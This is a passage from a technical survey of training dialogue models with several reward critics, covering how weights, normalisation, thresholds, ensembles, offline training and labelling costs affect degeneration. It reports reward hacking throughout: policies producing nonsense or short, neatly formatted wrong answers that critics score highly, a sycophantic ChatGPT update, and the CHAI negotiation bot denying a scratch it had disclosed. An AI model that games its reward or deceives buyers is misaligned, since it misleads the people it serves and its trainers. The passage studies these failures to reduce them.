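With only the BERT consistency critic, contradictions fell by 40%, perplexity rose by 20% and diversity fell by 37%. Quality dropped markedly, but much less than on MultiWOZ, where perplexity more than quadrupled and replies became unreadable. The table therefore supports a milder version of Shea and Yu's claim about degeneration. The supervised steps may have limited the damage, but Shea and Yu do not say whether the single-critic versions kept them.

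The evidence for the loss also comes entirely from automatic metrics. Human judges rated the full system but not the single-critic versions. The perplexity figures were probably computed on human replies, as in the earlier work whose method Song and colleagues followed. If so, the figures don't directly measure the text the policy generates.

The naturalness critic alone improved the language but hardly reduced contradictions. Replacing the consistency critic's small network with BERT made the critic more accurate but did not improve the language. Diversity was even lower, as one would expect when the reward does not include fluency.

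Using both critics reduced contradictions more than using the consistency critic alone, even though consistency had a smaller weight. This may be because the consistency critic is more accurate on natural sentences, which resemble its training data. If so, the naturalness critic helped by keeping the policy's sentences natural enough for the consistency critic to judge accurately.

The two-critic system was still far from human conversation. By the same automatic count, 48% of human replies followed from the persona and 1.16% contradicted it. A Transformer trained only with supervised learning contradicted its persona in 9% of replies, but it had better perplexity (28.1) and diversity (1505) than the two-critic system, which used an older recurrent design. The second critic repaired the damage the first had done to the language, but a better underlying model improved fluency more than either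 critic did.

### How one critic's score can pay for another's

Song and colleagues define an ideal reply as both natural and consistent with the persona. A weighted sum doesn't require both, because a high score from one critic can make up for a low score from the other. The next table adds invented naturalness scores to the four-reply example and gives the total reward for three values of λ.

| Reply | Consistency | Naturalness | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.95 |
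|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, a cat called Tom" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | **0.68** | 0.79 |
| B: "No, never" | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.46 | −0.12 | **0.82** |
| C: "What about you?" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| D: "cat tom cat my cat tom" | 0.95 | 0.05 | **0.77** | 0.59 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.4 the right answer wins by 0.68 to 0.59. When λ is below about 0.32, D wins, even though both critics scored it correctly. When λ is above about 0.93, the contradiction wins because it sounds slightly more natural than the right answer.

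At λ = 0.4, one point of consistency adds as much reward as 1.5 points of naturalness. D's lead of 0.35 over A in consistency can therefore offset a naturalness deficit of up to 0.525. Its actual deficit is 0.75, so A gets the higher reward. But if the naturalness critic wrongly gives D a score of 0.3, the deficit shrinks to 0.5 and D gets the higher reward, 0.69 to 0.68. The policy with the highest expected reward then produces nonsense every time, even though the critic still scores D far below A for naturalness.

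If consistency also ran from 0 to 1, with the weights unchanged, A would score 0.80 and the overrated D about 0.71, so A would rank above D despite the same error. Whether an error matters therefore depends on the weights and scales together, and a λ that works with one pair of critics may fail with another.

A KL penalty helps here, because it can be much weaker once the second critic is added. To keep D less likely than A, β had to stay above 0.061 with the consistency critic alone, but only above about 0.002 with both critics and the error. Imperfect protections can therefore work together when neither would be enough alone.

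### Combining rewards for large models

When several critics' scores are added together, GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group of replies can hide how many critics a reply passed. Suppose two critics each give 0 or 1, and a group contains two replies. If one reply fails both critics and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO rescales both pairs to −1 and +1, so training pushes as hard for passing one critic as for passing both. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each critic's scores separately before adding them, so that the two cases stay distinct.

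*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives two more reasons for rescaling each critic's scores separately. With a shared scale, the critic with the widest range dominates. When critics disagree, their scores can also nearly cancel out, and the resulting tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. If the group in the four-reply example contained only A and the overrated D, their totals would differ by 0.01, and GRPO would turn this into −1 for A and +1 for D.

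Separate rescaling can fail too. In a group of just A and D, it makes A's large lead in naturalness equal to D's smaller lead in consistency. Consistency has the larger weight, so D gets the higher total even when both critics are right. With all four replies in the group, A has clearly the highest total. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that separate rescaling still implicitly chooses weights, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other's updates. It proposes combining policies instead of rewards.

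Even accurate rewards on the same scale can combine badly if some are easier to earn than others. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Once these filled most groups of sampled answers, training had few correct answers left to reinforce.

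The training made the model worse at mathematics. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format score rose from 25.6 to 94.4. Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to each of the other rewards raised accuracy only to 45.9%.

Yuan and colleagues then let the weights change during training. With $K$ rewards, the weight of reward $i$ is

$$w_i=K\cdot\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

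$S_i$ grows when the reward's average is below those of the other rewards, $V_i$ grows when its scores vary widely, and $P_i$ grows when the reward has stopped improving or is falling, so a reward that the policy already earns nearly every time loses influence. Accuracy rose to 60.7%, but the format score ended at 70.2, well below its level with fixed weights.

For general chat, adaptive weights made little difference. The rewards were one reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose together. The same four-billion-parameter model scored 57.9 before training, 78.9 after training with fixed weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones. These results came from the reward model used in training, so they cannot show whether the policy had exploited it.

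Adaptive weights might even backfire with a persona critic. About half of human replies neither follow from the persona nor contradict it, so the average consistency score stays low even in good conversation. A rule that favours lagging rewards could therefore keep raising the weight on consistency. In the four-reply example, that means lowering λ, and reply D scores highest once λ falls to 0.32.

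### Stopping at a threshold

Another approach is to reward each quality only up to the point where more of it stops helping. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched the human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

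They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. As each reward increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they took the turning points as thresholds. Because the two rewards influence each other, the best pair of thresholds differed from the two found separately, and using that pair gave better results.

The policy then had to stay as close as possible to the original model while reaching each threshold $\theta_i$:

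$$\max_\pi\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]\ge\theta_i$$

Each reward has a weight $\mu_i$. Training raises the weight while the average reward is below its threshold and lowers it when the average is above. In a stricter version, the policy must meet each threshold exactly. A weight can then become negative, so that training reduces a reward that has exceeded its threshold.

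Both versions scored better in evaluation than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had chosen those weights from ten trial runs. When they ran the stricter version and ordinary training for three times as long, the stricter version was more stable.

With a single critic, this method amounts to choosing β automatically, because the best policy has the same form as under a KL penalty, with $\mu=1/\beta$. In the four-reply example with only the consistency critic, a threshold of 0.59 gives the policy for β = 0.2, which writes nonsense 1.8% of the time. Raising the threshold by 10%, to 0.65, increases that to about 14%. Moskovitz and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity. The policy over-optimised the rewards when they set the thresholds 10% too high, and levelled off at a lower evaluation score when they set them 10% too low.

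Thresholds therefore remove the need to choose weights, but researchers must instead know when a critic stops being reliable. This requires measuring real quality at least occasionally during training. In this experiment, the evaluation score was an average of six automatic measures of word overlap and diversity, which the researchers chose because it fell when either reward was optimized too far. They did not intend it as a model of human preferences, so the results don't show that people would prefer the replies. The learned weights also sometimes varied widely during training, and the method has not yet been shown to work with more than two rewards.

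### Several critics for the same quality

The critics so far measured different qualities. An ensemble combines several critics that measure the same quality, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves when this works. Let $R_n$ be the average of $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same training process, and $\bar r$ the average that process would give with unlimited models. As $n$ grows, the true quality of the best policy under $R_n$ approaches that of the best policy under $\bar r$, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If $\bar r$ equals true quality, the ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit. If all the models share a bias, $\bar r$ has that bias too, and adding more models doesn't remove it.

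The naturalness critic's mistake about D shows why averaging critics helps with independent errors but not shared ones. D wins if its naturalness score exceeds 0.275, which requires an error of more than 0.225. Suppose that critics make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, ignoring the limits of the scale. D would then win 18% of the time with one critic, but only 2% of the time with the average of five. If all five make the same mistake and give D a score of 0.3, their average is also 0.3 and D still wins. Even with independent errors, a policy that could reach a thousand different replies like D would find about 20 that the ensemble overrated enough to win.

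*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging early results for ensembles, using a larger reward model to stand in for human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used actual human preferences and reached a more mixed conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They turned each into five reward models, again varying the seed.

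The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about replies that a policy had optimised. Two models with different initial training usually chose different replies as the best of 16. Ensembles were therefore more useful when their members came from different initial training runs than when they shared one. In a summarisation test, a single critic or an ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries, and a separate, larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary summary. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time with a single critic, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and 90% with an ensemble whose initial training varied.

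None of this prevented habits that every critic scored highly. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both when it was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained against most of the individual critics. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people had not favoured them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was overall quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that contains little information has few errors.

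Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the critics extrapolate in the same wrong direction once replies differ enough from their training data. Agreement among critics is therefore weak evidence that an unusual reply is good, and ensembles are poorly suited to detecting canned replies, which every critic of the same kind may score highly. A critic that scores a different quality, or one that trains on the policy's latest replies, is more likely to detect them.

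### Does every added critic create a new loophole?

One objection to adding critics is that each has errors of its own, which the policy can learn to exploit. Developers must also choose each critic's weight and pay for it to score every reply. In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the format and length rewards let the policy score well while getting the answer wrong. The question reward that Jaques and colleagues gave their chatbots had a similar effect without a KL penalty. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had made ChatGPT sycophantic.

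In the ablation by Song and colleagues, adding the naturalness critic improved every measure in the table, including the one the consistency critic was meant to improve. This is direct evidence that the two critics did not work against each other. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining reward models as a practical way to bring the reward closer to what developers want, but notes that over-optimisation has no fully satisfactory solution.

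*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports that using several rewards both helped and caused problems in training search agents, which look up information before answering. An agent rewarded only for its answer's overlap with the correct one collapsed, while an agent with several rewards did not. But simply adding the rewards together also led to reward hacking, and in one run the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma then made the other rewards depend on correctness, so that an agent could not earn them in full with a wrong answer.

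This remedy suggests that the objection applies mainly to sums. In a sum, every new critic is another source of reward, and a policy can get its reward from whichever critic is easiest to satisfy. If a reply has to satisfy every critic, adding one can shrink the set of replies that pass but not enlarge it. A simple way to approximate this requirement is to multiply the scores. In the four-reply example, with consistency rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the product is 0.64 for A and 0.05 for D. Even when the naturalness critic overrates D at 0.3, D's product is only 0.29.

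Multiplication makes a wrongly low score more harmful. If the naturalness critic wrongly gave A a score of 0.05, A's product would fall to 0.04, and "What about you?" would win with 0.35. A policy that starts out failing one critic also gets almost no reward for improving on the others, so it may learn slowly or not at all. A weighted sum rewards improvement on any critic from the start, which makes learning easier but also makes the reward easier to exploit.

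## What do critics and human raters cost?

Shea and Yu called online reinforcement learning expensive because the policy must keep generating new replies and needs several trained critics or human critics. The total cost comes from generating replies, running the critics, labelling their training data, retraining them as the policy changes, and repeating whole runs to find good weights.

### The work behind one 15-word reply

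Song and colleagues sampled five endings at each word position before the last. A 15-word reply therefore needs 70 sampled completions, which together with the original make 71 replies for each critic to score, or 142 scores with two critics. Each update used a batch of 32 replies, so at that length it needed about 2,270 completed replies and 4,540 scores.

The classifiers run more often than this because the consistency critic runs once for each of the persona's four or five lines. The total is 11,000 to 14,000 classifier runs per update.

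The policy also writes far more than it learns from. If a reply has $T$ words and training samples $N$ endings at each position, all ending at the same length, the policy writes

$$T+N\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

words. For 15 words and five endings, that is 540. The number grows with the square of the length, so a 500-word answer from a modern assistant would require about 624,000 words. Methods that give every token the same credit avoid this, because they need only the finished reply and one score from each critic.

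### Why generation takes most of the time

A language model needs one pass through its network for every token it generates. A classifier or reward model can process a finished reply in a single pass, as *Jet-RL* (2025) describes for the scoring stage of a standard training run. Generation therefore usually takes longer than scoring.

According to *RLHFSpec* (2025), generation takes more than 68% of the time in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training assistants on people's preferences. The share rises with the length of the replies. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% to 91% for code and mathematics models writing up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found 49% on a workload with shorter responses. The share for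 ordinary conversation is probably closer to 49%.

The policy can't simply reuse old replies, because each update changes what it would write. Some of the new replies are wasted. Gholipour and colleagues point out that when all the replies in a GRPO group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, even though they take as much compute to generate as any others.

Using a large language model as a judge can cost more than generating the text it judges. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, paid about $16 to generate over 100,000 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model. Judging them cost $1,053, because a model four times the size compared each pair of replies 32 times.

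### What has to fit in memory

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback uses four models. The table shows estimates of their memory use if each has 8 billion parameters. The estimates follow a common rule of thumb of 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen model and 16 for a model in training, which also needs room for gradients and optimiser state. They exclude the working memory needed to process text.

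| Model | Job | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the replies | Training | 128 GB |
| Value function | Predicts the reward still to come | Training | 128 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies the KL penalty | Frozen | 16 GB |
| Reward model | Scores the replies | Frozen | 16 GB |

GRPO drops the value function and uses the average score of several replies to the same prompt as its baseline. In this example, dropping the value function cuts memory from 288 to 160 GB, which fits Verma's estimate that GRPO frees close to half. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives another reason to drop the value function. PPO, the older method that uses one, did much worse than GRPO on mathematics at a common default setting and nearly matched it only after careful tuning.

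PPO's value function can still save compute overall. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, including some with agents that carry out tasks on the command line. With small batches, PPO matched GRPO's results in about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With the largest batches, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

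Papers often call GRPO "critic-free" because it has no value function, but something must still score every reply. In this example, a second frozen reward model would add only 16 GB of memory and one more forward pass per reply. The main expense of a new critic is usually its training data.

### What labels cost

The consistency critic that Song and colleagues used was trained on 310,110 sentence pairs, which a program labelled using a much smaller set of human annotations. Welleck and colleagues paid crowdworkers to summarise each of 10,832 persona sentences as a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). The program matched these triples to lines of dialogue and applied rules to label the pairs. For example, it labelled two sentences with the same triple as entailment, and sentences that gave different heights for the speaker as a contradiction. This produced about 29 training pairs per human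 annotation.

Labeling pairs by rule saved money but introduced errors. Welleck and colleagues had three people check each of the 16,500 test pairs, and for a quarter of the pairs, fewer than two agreed with the rule's label.

Judging which of two replies is better has no such shortcut, and estimates of its price vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the cost of a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives general figures for annotating an example, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculates its prices from Google's and OpenAI's published rates. Banerjee and colleagues base theirs on what crowdworkers earned for a 2022 dataset.

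| Source | Human label | Language-model label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Balancing the Budget*, 2025 | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | $0.10–0.70 | – |
| Lambert, as of 2026 | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.01–0.02 |

These figures cover different tasks, so they give only a rough trend. Labels from models have become several times cheaper since 2023, but there is no sign of a similar drop for human labels. Training on a label costs very little by comparison. *Balancing the Budget* describes fine-tuning a model on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, which is less than 0.02 cents per example.

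To test how much each kind of label improves a model, Banerjee and colleagues also trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters directly on comparisons, without a separate critic, and had a language model rate the results. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the possible improvement, while the same money spent on human data produced little. At $13,000, human data overtook synthetic data for two of the three models on general helpfulness and for none on summarisation.

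Spending more on cheap synthetic labels eventually stopped helping, though. When the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, one model's win rate fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human labels did not always help either. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse.

### Why people can't score every reply

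A run of 200 updates with 512 replies each produces 102,400 replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, paid crowdworkers about $23 an hour to compare chatbot replies, and each judgement took about 25 seconds. At that rate, having people judge every reply in the run once would take about 711 hours and cost about $16,000.

A company could afford that, but the delay is harder to accept. The policy can't make its next update until the scores arrive, and every new run needs new scores. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, so this run would take them eight months to a year.

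One judgement per reply is also unreliable. Two researchers on Banerjee's team judged the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. Pang and colleagues asked five crowdworkers about each comparison and took the majority answer, which matched their own expert judgement 86% of the time. Five judgements per reply would raise the cost of the example run to about $82,000.

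Some raters don't pay attention. Shea and Yu recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They admitted only workers in the United States with at least 400 completed tasks and a 95% completion rate, but these workers were still often disengaged and sometimes did not write fluent English. Switching to recruitment by email, on social media and in person led to much better conversations but fewer participants. Pang and colleagues kept using crowdworkers, but 10% of their questions had an obvious answer. They threw out all ratings from any worker who got too many of these wrong and paid for new ones.

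Users of a deployed chatbot could rate replies for free, but few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a programming assistant for nine weeks. They voted thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, collecting 102,400 votes would take about 17 million turns.

### Learning from how users react

Even when users don't vote, their next messages can show how they reacted. *Reading Between the Lines* estimates that the sentiment of such messages could be used to evaluate about 67% of conversations, compared with the 2% that contained a vote. Jaques and colleagues' chatbots, described earlier, learned from reactions of this kind.

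Pang and colleagues tested several user reactions using 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had written to the public. For each reaction, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and the bot's reply whether the user would respond that way. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the reaction. The table compares these chosen replies with ordinary ones. Crowdworkers judged the comparisons, and the margin is the percentage the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 identified the controversial and unfriendly replies.

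| Reaction sought | Margin | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any response at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A response of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful response of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies to keep the user talking made the bot more provocative and no better. Choosing replies to draw long responses from the user gave the best margin but also more unfriendly replies, perhaps because annoyed people write more. Choosing replies to draw a joyful reaction worked well on all three measures.

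These classifiers needed no paid labels, but they were right only 60% to 76% of the time on balanced test data. Choosing among 20 candidates leaves limited room to exploit such a critic's mistakes, but Pang and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning might need extra protection against policies that exploit them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also describes feedback in users' messages as a noisy training signal.

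### How a reward model stretches human labels

A reward model turns a limited set of human comparisons into a score for any reply. In the usual design, it gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts these numbers until they predict people's choices:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time, and a reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Once trained, the model can score new replies without human raters.

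At $1.30 each, 10,000 comparisons cost $13,000, or about 13 cents per score when spread over the 102,400 replies in the example run. If ten runs use the same reward model, the cost per score falls to just over one cent, plus the cost of computing.

Developers can also get more from each human label before they train the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* had people verify fewer than 500,000 comparisons and used these to guide the automatic selection of tens of millions more. Careful selection mattered more than volume. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the selected comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

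### Why the labels go out of date

The calculation for ten runs assumes that the reward model stays accurate, but as a policy trains, its replies become less like the ones people labelled. Lambert therefore recommends collecting comparisons of replies from the current model or a recent version of it, which makes labelling a recurring cost. Ten thousand new comparisons would cost another $13,000 and take the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators three to five weeks. Buying comparisons from a data company may not be faster, since Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks.

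The cost of retraining a critic on new data depends on where the labels come from. Song and colleagues could retrain their naturalness critic constantly because its labels were free, but they would have had to pay for new labels to retrain the consistency critic.

The argument for refreshing critics is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Lambert calls the advantage of fresh comparisons an assumption of the field, and Song and colleagues did not test a frozen naturalness critic. BlenderBot exploited the ATT metric with exclamation marks, which shows that a frozen critic can fail badly, but nobody tested whether retraining the metric would have prevented the failure.

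### Paying for the weights

Each additional critic also needs a weight, and testing a weight properly takes a full training run. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, and every critic gets some weight, there are 9 possible combinations for two critics, 36 for three and 84 for four. Developers rarely try them all, but even Moskovitz and colleagues' ten trial runs for two rewards required repeating the text generation ten times. Using critics that need less compute doesn't reduce the number of runs. Adaptive weights and thresholds can, though they add settings of their own.

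### When online training is the cheaper option

Shea and Yu trained their model on fixed data in about 36 hours on two GPUs. At the $1.75 an hour quoted above for a similar card, that would cost about $126. They also trained an online version for comparison but did not report its cost, so their study doesn't show how much the offline method saved.

The offline method also needed labels. Its rewards came from the same 310,110 sentence pairs that Song and colleagues used to train their critic. After matching the pairs to conversations and filtering them, Shea and Yu had about 42,000 usable replies, whereas a critic trained on the pairs can score any number of new pairs.

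Shea and Yu acknowledged that the biggest limitation of their approach was that getting more training examples would mean collecting conversations from people or having a language model write them. They wrote that online methods can produce as many samples as needed "with no increase in cost over time". That is true of labels but not of computing, since generating each new reply takes GPU time. The extra samples are also only as useful as the critic's judgement of them, and if the critic needs new human labels as the policy changes, online training also involves paying for data.

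### Which costs have fallen

As of 2026, Shea and Yu's argument is strongest for human critics. People still take about as long to read a reply as before, and checking for careless raters still adds to the cost.

The cost of several trained critics is now a weaker objection. Developers no longer need dozens of completions to score one short reply, they can often do without a value function, and a language model can label an example for about a cent. According to Lambert, many teams new to this kind of training now skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. A small team can therefore afford a second critic if someone has already built a suitable one or a language model can supply reliable labels.

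Generation is still the largest computing cost in most published measurements. Cheaper hardware and software lower the price of each token, but longer replies and larger batches offset some of the saving.

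## Does training on fixed data avoid the problem?

Online training needs a critic that can judge anything the policy writes, including text unlike the critic's own training data. Offline training uses a fixed set of recorded replies instead of new ones from the policy. Shea and Yu argued that this makes a fluency reward unnecessary. Their training set contained only human-written replies, so they expected their model to avoid the "incoherent, nonsensical responses" they called a common problem in online training.

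Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, made a similar case for summarisation, translation and question writing. An online policy might find good text that differs from the human examples, but they knew of no reward that could reliably identify it, so they expected little benefit from letting the policy explore.

Training on fixed data removes one cause of degeneration. Nobody scores the policy's own text, so a reply like "cat tom cat my cat tom" can't get a high score and become more common. But the policy can still write any string of words, and each update on a recorded reply also changes the probabilities of replies outside the data.

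### A chatbot that learned nonsense offline

Jaques and colleagues trained one of the incoherent chatbots described earlier entirely on a fixed set of recorded exchanges. Without a KL penalty, it wrote lines such as "where did you say to me?". Dialogue models had written the recorded replies, so this result doesn't directly contradict Shea and Yu's argument about human text. The reward for asking questions also contributed to the incoherence. But Jaques and colleagues identified another cause that would exist even with perfect data.

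Their bot used Q-learning, which trains a value function $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total reward that follows from writing word $a$ in state $s$. The training target for a recorded word is

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

The first term is the recorded reward. The second is the discounted value of the best next word, according to the value function itself. If that word never follows this context in the data, its value is a guess. The same is true for most of a 20,000-word vocabulary, and taking the maximum tends to select a guess that is too high.

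Suppose every possible next word has a true value of 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 20,000 estimates will then be about 1.4. Training moves the estimated value of the previous word towards this inflated figure, and taking the maximum at that earlier step inflates it again. The bot ends up preferring words because their values are poorly estimated.

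Online training can correct a critic that overrates a word. The policy generates the word, the reward is lower than the critic predicted, and the critic's estimate falls. Offline training never tests the word this way, so the error remains.

Jaques and colleagues made the value estimates more cautious by running the value network several times with random parts switched off and keeping the lowest prediction. This raised the fluency rating only from 2.36 to 2.46 out of 7. The KL penalty helped more, so this offline method needed a fluency constraint too.

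### Letting a language model write and a value function choose

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) limits the harm the value function can do by having it score messages that a language model has written. Its chatbot plays the seller in CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations over goods from 6,682 real advertisements. The language model, GPT-2, first learned from these negotiations, with a placeholder for each price. At each turn, GPT-2 writes five candidate messages, the system draws five candidate prices, and the value function scores all 25 combinations. Always sending the highest-scoring combination made the conversations repetitive, so the system picks one at random, favoring higher scores.

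The reward for a sale was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, and a rejected deal carried a 20-point penalty. During training, the value target took the maximum only over messages that GPT-2 had proposed. In the example above, the highest of five estimates would be about 1.12, so the error is much smaller than with 20,000 estimates.

Verma and colleagues tested the seller against five automated buyers. They compared it with GPT-2 alone, the method Lewis and colleagues used for books, hats and balls, and an earlier system by He and colleagues that chooses a type of move and retrieves a ready-made sentence for it. The table gives averages over the five buyers.

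| Seller | Deals accepted | Revenue as a fraction of list price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Method of Lewis and colleagues | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Best system of He and colleagues | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| CHAI, best version | 88.7% | 0.67 |

The best version of CHAI also lowered the values of actions missing from the data. Two versions with other safeguards closed 80% to 82% of deals and earned about the same revenue.

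Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three sellers. On five-point scales, they rated CHAI 4.31 for fluency and GPT-2 alone 4.06. These ratings should be close, because GPT-2 generates the text for both. CHAI scored much higher on coherence, at 3.91 against 2.66.

CHAI's reward depended only on the price and the deal, so its value function was not trained to favor honest messages, as Verma and colleagues acknowledged. CHAI told one buyer that a piece of network equipment had a small scratch and, when the buyer brought this up, replied, "It is not scratched." Also in normal English, it told another buyer that a couch and love seat had originally cost $65, just after asking $66 for them.

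CHAI stays fluent mainly because reinforcement learning doesn't choose its individual words, much as with the frozen decoder that Zhao and colleagues used. Jaques and colleagues also had a value function choose among a language model's suggestions, but their bot chose one word at a time and wrote badly. CHAI chooses among whole messages, so errors in its value function can lead it to pick a poor message but can't garble the wording. *DiPS* (2026) applies the same idea to persuasion. Its value function, trained offline, selects which of several fixed personas writes each reply.

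Shea and Yu cited this negotiation study by Verma and colleagues for their claim about degeneration. In their introduction, Verma and colleagues describe degeneration as a danger for policies trained against a simulated human, but their experiments don't test this. They cite two studies for keeping language close to the data, including the offline study by Jaques and colleagues.

### Rewarding and punishing recorded replies

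Shea and Yu avoided value functions by giving each recorded reply a fixed label. They found sentence pairs in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* that linked a persona line to a reply from PersonaChat. They added the line to the speaker's persona in that conversation and removed any others that might clash with it. A reply that followed from the new line got a reward of 1, and one that contradicted it got −1. They dropped replies that did neither, which left the about 42,000 replies mentioned earlier.

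People wrote the punished replies for a different persona or conversation, so these replies are as fluent as the rewarded ones. In one example, the speaker was born in London, so the reply "i grew up in a very small town" got a reward of −1.

The policy gradient normally averages over replies that the policy writes. To use recorded replies instead, Shea and Yu put the reply's label in place of the estimated reward and multiplied each word's part of the gradient by a weight:

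$$w_t\approx\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, which is whatever produced the recorded text. The importance weight $w_t$ corrects for the difference between that policy and the one being trained. If the trained policy would now use a word twice as often as the people who wrote the data, that word counts double. The exact weight multiplies these ratios over all the words so far, but the product has very high variance, so Shea and Yu used the single ratio and accepted some bias.

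Nobody knows how likely the original writers were to choose each word, so methods have to make an assumption about the denominator. GOLD, Pang and He's method, treats all recorded text as equally likely and drops the denominator. Shea and Yu's alternative, VaRMI, assumes that supervised training has already made the policy similar to the people who wrote the good replies, so the ratio of their word probabilities is about 1.

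| Reply | GOLD weight | VaRMI weight |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the persona (+1) | $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ | 1 |
| Contradicts the persona (−1) | $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ | $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ |

VaRMI halved the relative variation of the weights, from 3.81 to 1.91, which makes the updates less noisy.

### Why the weights matter for fluency

A good reply has a weight of 1, so it gets an ordinary supervised update. VaRMI therefore keeps training the model to write human sentences while penalizing contradictions.

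Weighting the updates on bad replies by $\pi$, the model's current probability for the word, makes the penalty shrink as the word becomes rare. Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, a weighted update lowers the probability itself, which can't go below zero. An unweighted update lowers the logarithm of the probability, which has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the word down long after it has become rare.

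Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, used nearly the same combination for mathematics problems, with full weight on good answers and a fading weight on bad ones. They explained that unweighted punishment of recorded answers damages the model's parameters and eventually causes degenerate behaviour. An online policy avoids this because it rarely samples an answer that has become unlikely, whereas a fixed dataset presents the same bad answer on every pass. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with unweighted updates, its accuracy fell substantially as it diverged from the model that had generated the data.

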